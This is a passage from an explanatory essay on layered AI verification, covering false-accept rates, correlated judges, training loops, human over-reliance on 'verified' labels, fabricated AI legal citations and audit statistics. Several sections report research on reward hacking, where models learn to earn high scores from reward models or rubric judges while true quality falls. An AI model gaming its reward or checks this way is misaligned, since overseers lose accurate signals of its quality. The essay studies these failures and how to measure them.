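Retries can also affect later models if a developer trains on the accepted drafts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that flawed solutions that rarely pass have more chances to enter the training data when very large numbers of solutions are generated. The next model may then learn from the flawed solutions as if they were correct.

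### A training loop with a steady 3% error rate

Rajput and colleagues tried to make their cascade cheaper by training the student on its rejected answers. Each round had four steps.

1. The student answered a new batch of questions.
2. The verifier accepted or rejected each answer.
3. A teacher model wrote a replacement for each rejected answer.
4. The student trained on the replacements collected so far.

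If this worked, the student would make fewer mistakes each round and the system would need the teacher less often. Rajput and colleagues tested it on school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. By the verifier's measure, about 3% of the answers that users would receive were wrong in every round. Measured against the answer key, the error rate was between 14% and 32%. It stayed near 13% in a comparison system whose student received no training.

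A simplified example shows why the verifier's figure hardly moved. Suppose the student gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, the verifier rejects half of those, and the teacher corrects every rejected answer. Users receive the other 100 wrong answers. If the developer runs the same verifier over the delivered answers, it finds no errors, because it has already accepted those 100. If the student gets worse and makes 400 mistakes, and the verifier again rejects half, users receive 200 wrong answers and the verifier still finds none. Training doesn't directly correct these errors, because the student learns only from answers that the verifier rejected.

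Training made the student worse at mathematics, and in some versions it collapsed completely as its output format broke down. The student didn't learn to fool its verifier, but the experiment still shows that a verifier's own figures can hide a decline, whatever causes it.

The result comes from a single training run. Rajput and colleagues tried the loop on only two small student models, and neither improved. Exact matching may again have counted some correct but badly formatted answers as wrong, which matters more when training damages the format. Still, the verifier's figure differed from the answer-key score by at least 11 points throughout, and the gap roughly tripled at its widest.

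Rajput and colleagues also predict what would happen if the loop did improve the student. If *q* is the student's initial error rate and *α* is the verifier's false-accept rate, the errors the verifier accepts make up a share *qα* of all answers. Training does not directly correct these errors, so delivered error should fall no further than about *qα*, unless what the student learns from rejected answers also helps it avoid the errors the verifier accepts.

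In a simulation of this, a much simpler student began with an error rate of 43.8%. The verifier accepted 76.4% of the errors, so *qα* was 33.4%. After eight rounds, delivered error had fallen to 24.9%, so the lessons partly carried over. It fell only to 29.6% when the student also trained on its own accepted answers as if they were all correct. The verifier reported less than 5% error in both cases.

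Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that some lasting error was almost built in, because the simulated verifier accepted everything in one fixed region of questions. When they stacked four verifiers in series, each with a different, independently chosen region, delivered error fell from about 25% to 14%. Stacking therefore helped even inside a training loop, but the simulation made the verifiers independent, which real verifiers are not.

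### Ensembles and over-optimisation

In Rajput and colleagues' loop, the student learned from the teacher's corrections. Many developers instead train a model directly to earn high scores from a reward model. The outputs improve up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while quality falls, because the model has learned to produce outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

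One defence is to use several reward models, so that an output can't succeed by exploiting just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this. One version trains on the lowest score from any of the models, and another lowers the reward when the models disagree.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it unless they have more information about unfamiliar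 responses.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how a search exploits shared mistakes. If the errors of nine similar judges have a correlation of 0.4, about the level Kohli measured, then by the formula for effective votes, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only to 47% of a single judge's.

Now suppose a system generates *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner tends to be a response that the judges overrated. If *v* is the variance of the average error, and large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab prove that the score overstates the winner's quality by at most

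√(2*v* ln *K*)

on average, apart from any bias that affects every response to the same prompt equally. By this bound, nine judges facing 139 responses are no safer than one judge facing ten. Real systems may do better than the bound, but it shows how more searching can use up the protection that extra judges provide.

Disagreement between judges isn't a reliable warning either. Suppose every judge gives a false but polished answer an eight out of ten. They would give the same scores to a good answer that deserved an eight, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that without an outside reference or further assumptions, the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

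### Training against a checklist

Many developers now train models on open-ended tasks using a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge marks as met or unmet. A rubric can make the goal clearer, but the judge's biases still affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. Averaging several judges reduces the noise and any bias that only one of them has. It would do little to reduce a bias that most of them share, such as the strong preference for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

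*RubricArmor* (2026) summarises evidence that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their overall quality falls. It proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes any particular criterion harder to exploit. Omitting criteria can't help much if the judge is wrong about all of them in the same way.

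The studies of rubric training mostly use other language models to measure hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. On medical and scientific rubrics, each panel member matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. A model that scores well with the training judge but not the panel has probably exploited that judge. If it scores well with both, it may have improved, or it may have exploited a weakness that all four judges share.

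### Retraining the verifier

Advocates of stacking can reply that most of these experiments hold the verifier fixed, which a developer doesn't have to do. When the generator starts making a new kind of mistake, the developer can collect examples and train the verifier on them. The false-accept rate might then stay low even as the generator improves. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites two systems from the same year, ARCO and DynamicRubric, that build on the idea of developing the evaluation together with the model.

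The best evidence for the reply is DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier was trained on newly labelled proofs as the project went on. Human experts gave its final proofs very high marks. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare the system with one that kept the original verifier, so it isn't clear how much the retraining contributed. Iyengar's work on reward models offers more modest support. Resetting the pass mark for each generator was enough to remove the stronger generator's advantage, but Iyengar did this with answers already marked right or wrong.

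Retraining also needs labels that identify errors the current verifier accepts. DeepSeekMath-V2 could eventually get its labels by analysing each proof many times, but repeated analysis can't supply the date of the village bridge. Someone would have to look it up before the answer could be used as a training example. If the developer used the verifier's own verdicts as labels, retraining would teach the verifier that the wrong dates it had accepted were correct.

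## How people treat an output marked as verified

A person usually reads an output after the stack accepts it, acting as one more verifier, but may read less carefully if the output is labelled "verified". Sceptics argue that adding a layer can therefore lower total reliability even though the layer catches real errors. Advocates of stacking reply that people can't read everything closely anyway, and that a good layer lets them concentrate on the doubtful cases.

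### How much attention a layer can cost

Suppose the research assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong. With no verifier, an analyst reads every draft closely, catches 80% of the wrong ones and uses the other 40. The developer adds a verifier that accepts all the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones, so only 60 wrong drafts reach the analyst. An analyst who still catches 80% of the wrong drafts will use 12 of them, but one who trusts the label and stops checking will use all 60.

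The table shows how many wrong drafts the analyst uses under three layers with different false-accept rates. The comparison figure is 40.

| Wrong drafts that the analyst catches | Layer accepts 10% of wrong drafts | Layer accepts 30% | Layer accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 60% | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| 40% | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| 20% | 16 | 48 | 80 |
| 0% | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Let *h* be the share of wrong drafts that the analyst catches without the layer, *h*′ the share with it, and *L* the layer's likelihood ratio. If the analyst never rejects a correct draft, close reading divides the odds of an error by 1/(1 − *h*), and the layer divides them by *L*. The drafts that the analyst uses therefore become less reliable if

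*h*′ < 1 − *L*(1 − *h*).

With the layer that accepts 30% of wrong drafts, the total gets worse once the analyst catches fewer than a third of the wrong drafts it accepts. With the layer that accepts 50%, the total gets worse once the analyst catches fewer than 60% of them. The layer that accepts 10% can't make the total worse, because it misses fewer errors than the analyst did alone. With the earlier style check, whose likelihood ratio is 1, any drop in the analyst's attention makes the total worse.

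The analyst's catch rate may also fall even if the analyst reads just as carefully, because the mistakes that get past the layer tend to be subtler. That can't by itself let more mistakes through overall, because an equally careful analyst would have missed the same drafts without the layer. More mistakes get through only if the analyst reads less carefully.

### Four AI tools and 21 false quotations

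In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California employment case, a lawyer admitted filing appeal briefs that he had checked with AI but hadn't read in their final form. His client, Sylvia Noland, was a former leasing agent who had sued over her pay and other claims and lost without a trial. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the California Court of Appeal that he wrote the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, names those platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok.

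In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but the quoted words weren't in them. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) on when a party may ask a second time for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The real decision never mentions summary judgment, so anyone who opened it could have found the error.

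Nothing suggested that Noland knew about the fabrications, so the court decided her appeal on its merits, and she lost. It held that the appeal was frivolous and broke the rules of court. It ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and had another copy sent to the State Bar. The court did not object to lawyers using AI appropriately, but said they must have "personally read and verified" every citation they file. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, a federal appeals court later repeated that rule when it fined two other lawyers $15,000 each.

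The opposing lawyers don't seem to have caught the fabrications either. The court declined to award them anything, partly because they hadn't reported the problem and apparently learned of it only from the court's order.

Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, writes that the four tools amplified one another's fabrications. Mostafavi's account supports only the weaker claim that false quotations remained after the checks. It doesn't establish what he asked the tools to look for, whether they could look up cases, or whether the AI checks led him to file the brief without reading it. He said he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources, so he might have filed it unread even without the checks.

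Other lawyers have made similar mistakes. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 didn't exist. He later filed more false citations, and in February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

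Court records are a biased sample, because judges have no reason to write about a brief that an AI check corrected. These records can't show how often such checks work, or how often people read less because of them.

### The second nurse

Hospitals have much more experience with this problem. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order without hearing the first nurse's result, then compares it with what the first nurse prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "That's 2.5 millilitres, right?" The second nurse then has a number to agree with before calculating anything.

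*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks. A manager who counted signatures would have seen nearly complete compliance, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

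This is good evidence against relying on primed checks, but independent checks were too rare to judge. The broader evidence on independent checks is also limited. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites another systematic review, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review didn't define independence or measure how often nurses achieved it. Their weak results could mean that second checks don't work, or that few nurses performed them properly.

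Some studies favour double-checking. The intensive-care study itself credits it with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no second check didn't differ significantly from units that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the difference. Units that reported frequent errors may have introduced checks in response, or may have been more willing to report errors.

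Nurses have understandable reasons for not doing the full check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who observed children's wards called the primed checks "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some thought a second check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One said a dose that had been right on Wednesday was still right today. A user whose last 50 answers from an AI research assistant were fine could easily reason the same way. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation that tested hospital staff on giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

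### What confidence labels do

Experiments on AI outputs have mostly tested confidence labels and explanations rather than the word "verified". The largest recent one, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and, for most participants, added a sign of high or low confidence. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

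Participants who saw a sign of confidence gave answers an average rating of 3.77 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The signs were unrelated to whether an answer was correct, but they affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and participants only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sign of high confidence would have led anyone to check the answers less.

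In interviews before the experiment, one of eight participants said that a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check it herself. Others took confidence to mean the chance that the answer was correct, or how closely it followed its source. Some switched between meanings during the same interview. One interview doesn't show how common her reading is, but a label that says "verified" suggests that reading much more directly.

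In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured how much people checked AI answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and let them search the web or open links before deciding. People who saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each reasoning step did less outside checking than people who saw no scores. Those who saw uncertain words shaded in red agreed with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Although the displays warned of uncertainty rather than marking answers as verified, the step-by-step scores seem to have replaced some outside checking.

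*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. A "verified" label is an extreme case of this problem, since every accepted output gets the same label.

### Evidence without the verdict

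Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran experiments at Google DeepMind that resemble the nurses' two kinds of check. Paid online workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

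Without help, workers were right about 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged incorrectly. Workers who saw everything except the confidence score reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations reached 79.3% when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong, so this kind of help did no measurable harm. Like a nurse who starts from the original order, they had the evidence but not the first checker's conclusion.

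*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that people who received a language model's explanation of an answer trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors than people who had only the source document.

The benefit of showing evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with workers who had become better at the task, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy overall.

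### Where people look

An automated review can also point people to problems they would have missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without a review written by a language model. They judged most of the issues it raised to be valid, and tended to focus on the code it flagged instead of searching the rest. With the automated review, they found more low-severity problems but no additional high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

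The extra minor problems developers found may have been a real gain rather than wasted attention, since there was no reported drop in the number of serious problems they found. But with only 29 developers, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. Evidence from ordinary work is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. On average, the changes took longer to close.

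Advocates of stacking have stronger evidence from dividing the work between people and machines. A person isn't always the better final check. In the fact-checking experiment *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people working with an AI were right 66% of the time, while the AI alone was right 70%. On Jain and colleagues' full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unaided workers 80.6%, so asking people to decide every case would have made the results worse.

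Jain and colleagues instead had workers decide only where the AI fact-checker was unsure. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted responses, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining responses that agreed with the majority. Workers decided the 280 sentences (15% of the total) where that share was 62% or less. On those, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers also saw the quotations. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

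This is good evidence that automated checks can free people for harder cases. But nobody reviewed the 1,638 sentences the AI judged confidently, and the figures imply that it was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Those mistakes make up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. If a product labelled its confident judgements "verified", only a user who kept checking them could catch those mistakes.

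## How to find out whether a particular stack works

The developer of the research assistant can't take a false-accept rate from any of these studies, because the rate depends on the generator, the questions and the material that each layer sees. To measure it, the developer needs a set of questions with known answers, a record of every verdict and some human checking. Suppose the assistant has three layers, each a single call to a language model: a style check, a sufficiency check and a support check. The developer wonders whether to run the support check a second time.

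### What each layer sees

The cheapest step is to write down exactly what each layer receives and what would make it reject a draft.

| Layer | What it receives | Kind of check | An error it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The draft | Form | A false claim in good prose |
| Sufficiency | The question and the search results | Sufficiency | A draft that misreads the results |
| Support | The draft and the cited pages | Support | A claim copied from a mistaken page |

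No layer has anything to compare a cited page with, so a second support check would not fill that gap.

The list should come from the code and the logs, because names can be misleading. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited the confidence score of a commercial system that answers questions about an organisation's databases. The score combines several checks and determines whether the system shows an answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. One part, called SCHEMA, was supposed to check the numbers in the written answer, but it was defined to equal 1 whenever the system could measure it, so it could not distinguish good numbers from bad ones. A separate rule checked the numbers and capped the score when one had no source.

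Another part of the score measured how much five attempts at the same question agreed. If four attempts agreed and one differed, this part had the same value whether the user saw one of the four or the one that differed. This flaw mattered little in practice, but anyone who read the formula could have found both flaws without running a test.

### The generator's own errors

Next, the developer runs the assistant on 1,000 questions like those that users ask, all with known answers. As in Rajput and colleagues' experiments, no layer sees the answer key. The assistant gets 800 questions right and 200 wrong. Every layer then judges all 1,000 drafts, including those that an earlier layer rejected. Ordinary logs lack some of these judgments because a series stack stops at the first rejection.

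Testing a stack on errors planted in correct answers saves work, but it can overstate how many of the model's own errors the stack catches. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The designers had built the checks to catch the planted kinds of error, whereas the model's own mistakes were more often valid queries that answered a different question.

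Catch rates on planted errors also need a baseline. The system caught 70% to 100% of the planted errors, but it had already withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before anyone altered them. It let through 64.3% of all correct answers and 56.3% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.14 that the catch rate alone does not reveal.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, and seven of the errors got past every system. The paper acknowledges similar limitations. It drew the errors evenly from each category, but some categories may be much more common in real papers, and the hardest to catch may be the most common. It also didn't measure false alarms.

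Planted errors may be too easy or too hard. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, the verifiers caught 92% to 100% of the false citations designed to fool them. The hardest false citations to catch were those a language model had made up. In *Checking the Checkers*, an attack that searched for text a judge would wrongly accept pushed false-accept rates above 90% in 22 of 24 tests, but more realistic additions had much less effect. Planted errors are still a good way to confirm that a layer is switched on and rejects what it is defined to reject.

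Testing a verifier on another model's errors is also risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. If a developer uses the same model as generator and verifier, testing it on another model's errors would therefore underestimate its false-accept rate.

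The answer key needs checking too. Venkat and Anjali used a model to grade answers against a public test's reference answers, and it flagged about one in ten of the references as wrong. If the key marks correct answers as errors, a verifier that rightly accepts them will be scored as wrong.

### Two verdicts for each wrong answer

The developer runs the support check twice on each of the 200 wrong answers to find out what a second run would add. The runs must be fresh, because a stored copy of the first verdict would always match it. The check accepts an answer in 120 of the 400 runs. It accepts 31 answers twice, 58 once and 111 not at all.

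Han's theory of correlated layers needs two numbers from these counts:

*m*₁ = acceptances / verdicts = 120/400 = 0.30

*m*₂ = answers accepted twice / wrong answers = 31/200 = 0.155

Han's formula for the correlation between two verdicts then gives

*ρ* = (0.155 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.31.

If the two runs were independent, both would accept 9% of the 200 wrong answers, or 18. Both actually accept 15.5%, so the second run accepts about 52% of the errors that passed the first, rather than the 30% expected under independence. The 95% interval for the correlation between the runs is about 0.17 to 0.45, which rules out independence but is too wide to give a precise estimate.

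The developer also needs two verdicts on each of the 800 correct answers. Suppose each run accepts 760 of them, and 740 pass both runs. Then 92.7% of accepted answers are correct after one run (760 out of 820) and 96.0% after two (740 out of 771). If the runs were independent, the second figure would be 97.6%.

For two different verifiers, the developer can count how many wrong answers both accept. For three or more, it is safer to count how many wrong answers pass the whole stack, since correlations between pairs don't determine that number.

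The 31 answers are worth reading before trusting any of these results. If 12 of them were correct and the answer key was wrong, the correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.19.

Two verdicts are not enough to determine the most that more runs could achieve. The table compares two imaginary verifiers. Verifier A accepts 11.7% of the wrong answers every time and each of the other wrong answers 20.7% of the time. Verifier B accepts half the wrong answers 55.5% of the time and the other half 4.5% of the time.

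| Runs that must all accept | Wrong answers left with A, out of 200 | Wrong answers left with B, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 5 | 23 | 5 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.3 |

The developer's data fit A and B equally well. More runs would remove nearly every error under B, but would stop helping after about the third under A.

More verdicts per answer would separate A from B, but it takes many to distinguish errors that a verifier always accepts from errors that it accepts 97% of the time. The second kind will pass five runs in a row 86% of the time, but 50 in a row only 22% of the time. In Han's simulations, 50 verdicts per error were enough, but for 200 wrong answers that means 10,000 verdicts. Han advises spending the money on a different kind of verifier once the correlation is large.

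In the same simulations, with 4,000 errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts each gave an estimate of 0.274.

### Controls for a verifier that is merely suspicious

A verifier can catch most errors by rejecting anything that looks old or unusual. Testing it on ordinary correct answers may not reveal this, because few of them look that way. The developer needs to test it on correct answers that look old or unusual.

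Shah and colleagues built such controls for their study of outdated internet standards. For example, citing RFC 2821 as the email standard is wrong when the question asks about 2010 but right when it asks about 2005, before the standard was replaced. For a second set of controls, they used standards that newer ones had amended but not replaced.

In their pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading commercial models. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 citations that were right for their date, so its verdicts were no use for telling whether a document was current. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to five.

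The reasons a verifier gives for its objections also matter. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. When it saw both documents, it objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Counting every objection would have overstated how many outdated citations it correctly identified in the first case and how many current ones it wrongly called outdated in the second.

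In a series stack, rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason still keeps it from the user, so the developer should count flags when estimating reliability. The reasons help predict whether the stack will also catch wrong answers to other questions, and they matter even more if the assistant revises its drafts in response. However, a model's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict, so matched controls are stronger evidence than the explanation alone.

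Testing whether a verifier favours its own model family also requires matching. Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measures which family writes better answers. On that test, Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16 percentage points, while Yi appeared unbiased. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points.

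### Removing one layer at a time

The developer has recorded every layer's verdict on every draft, so they can find what the stack would have accepted without a given layer just by recounting. In this example, the style check accepts 90% of all drafts, and the sufficiency check accepts 95% of correct drafts and 90% of wrong ones. The errors of both checks are independent of the support check's.

| Stack | Model calls per draft | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliability |
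|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 3 | 650 | 49 | 93.0% |
| Without style | 2 | 722 | 54 | 93.0% |
| Without sufficiency | 2 | 684 | 54 | 92.7% |
| Without support | 2 | 684 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Support only | 1 | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| Support, run twice | 2 | 740 | 31 | 96.0% |

The support check accounts for nearly all of the gain in reliability. Running it twice gives higher reliability and yield than the full stack and uses one fewer call. If the developer had compared the full stack only with no checking, they would have seen reliability rise from 80% to 93% and might have credited all three layers.

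A fair comparison gives each alternative the same amount of computation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a method that rewrites a proof as separate blocks and checks each one. To test whether it worked only because it made many small checks, the researchers also checked each original step without the rewriting. That took 9.3 calls per solution, compared with 9.9 for the full method. The full method still did better, so the number of calls didn't explain its advantage.

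Venkat and Anjali compared a whole stack with one of its parts. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On their first set of questions, the result was 62% for the full score and 72% for agreement among the five attempts alone. Most of the loss came from a checklist whose score fell to zero if the answer contained any unsupported claim, even in a passing comment. That zero then overrode the agreement.

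They settled on a revised rule before testing it on a second set of questions. The full score reached 57% on that set, agreement alone 75%, and agreement combined with the other checks 73%. Adding the other checks to agreement removed 166 answers from those the system would show without a warning. Of these, 157 were correct and nine were wrong.

Checking agreement takes a lot of computation, however, because the system has to answer each question five times. Asking GPT-5.1 once how likely an answer was to be right did better than agreement on the second set, at 81%, but did worse when the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it returned exactly the same data as the reference. Adding one answer from another company's model to break ties raised agreement's score from 75% to 80%, and the gain held under the stricter marking.

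The result of a removal test applies only to the tasks tested. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for AI agents' work, has a component that supplies rules missing from the task description. Removing it made no difference on software repairs, but cut the agreement score from 0.787 to 0.472 on customer-style dialogues. A developer who tested only software repairs would have removed a useful component.

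Removing layers one at a time can also make two duplicate checks both look useless. If two support checks reject the same drafts, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both would let through everything they caught. The developer should therefore also try removing them together.

Some verification layers make results worse. In *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses using images, a critic reviewed the code that the agents ran. When the critic also reviewed planning and interpretation, the accuracy of the evidence fell by 10.2 percentage points.

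Small differences may be noise. When *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) removed a critic, performance fell by half a point on 480 test items, a drop that a handful of items could explain. Removing a step that retested proposed changes lowered performance by three points, which is somewhat firmer evidence that the step helps.

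The developer should also compare the stack with its best single verifier, but must use different drafts to choose that verifier and to score it. The top scorer among ten similar verifiers usually owes part of its score to luck. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* deals with this by choosing a system's settings on one half of the data and scoring them on the other, over 50 random splits.

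### Auditing what the stack accepts

All of this relies on questions with known answers, and users may ask different ones. The developer therefore has people check a random sample of answers that the stack has accepted in actual use. A good auditor researches the question afresh, without seeing the draft or relying on the pages it cites, then compares the results. Mixing in some rejected answers keeps the auditor from assuming that everything in the sample has already passed.

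Suppose the auditor checks 300 accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *e* is 1%. A higher error rate would make a clean audit even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, a clean audit of *n* answers supports a limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers.

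| Errors found in 300 answers | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of users. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which designs audits to detect cheating by companies that run AI models, makes the same point about services that handle billions of requests a day. Its formula also accounts for errors the auditor misses. If the auditor would notice only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, rather than 1%. If the auditor can't notice some kind of error, no sample is large enough to rule it out.

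An audit also tests the earlier estimates. If the developer runs the support check twice, about 4% of accepted answers should be wrong, or about 12 in a sample of 300. Finding 30 wrong answers would suggest that the 1,000 test questions were easier than real ones, or that their answer key was too lenient.

A stack's false-accept rate is the number of wrong outputs it accepts divided by all the wrong outputs it checks, but it is easy to divide by all accepted outputs instead. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), programs checked a model's counterexamples to mathematical claims, and a person then judged 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. Two of the accepted ones were invalid. The paper calls this a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but that figure is the share of accepted counterexamples that were invalid. With a sample of only 101,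 the true share could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a series of program checks on mathematical answers. It found no false acceptances in 400 responses and used the rule of three to set an upper limit of 0.75% on the false-acceptance rate. But the 400 included responses that the programs had rejected, so the limit for accepted responses alone is higher. The paper also judged the programs' results against those of a language-model judge, so it would not have detected an error that both missed.

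People's time usually limits an audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was a poor estimate of their accuracy but still useful for dividing answers into groups to sample separately. The developer can check some answers from each group and weight the results by the group's size. Extending the human labels with another model can also save work, but only if that model accepts correct answers much more often than wrong ones.

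Random sampling is the right way to estimate the error rate, but an inefficient way to find errors to fix. Rajput and colleagues simulated randomly auditing 40% of all outputs and using the audits to retrain the generator. This lowered the error rate among delivered outputs only from 25% to 22%. Most of the audits covered outputs on which the verifier already worked well. Sampling only from accepted outputs avoids some of this waste.

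### Published audits

Vendors rarely have to publish any of these measurements. Microsoft's figures for Critique, for example, came from a third language model's grades, not from checks against known answers or an audit of reports that users received.

Venkat and Anjali's study comes closer. It is unusually frank, since both work for the company they founded to develop the system, yet they report that its score performed poorly. But they tested a version written from the design documents, not the product itself, and used public test questions. Another language model marked most of the answers. When they rebuilt that marker, the same system's measured accuracy on the first set of questions rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, although agreement still beat the original score. Two people checked ten answers and agreed with the model's marking every time. Those ten weren't a random sample, and even if they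 had been, the marker could still have been wrong on up to 26% of answers.

A customer comparing products could ask each vendor how many accepted answers it has audited, who checked them and how many were wrong.

### When nobody has the answer

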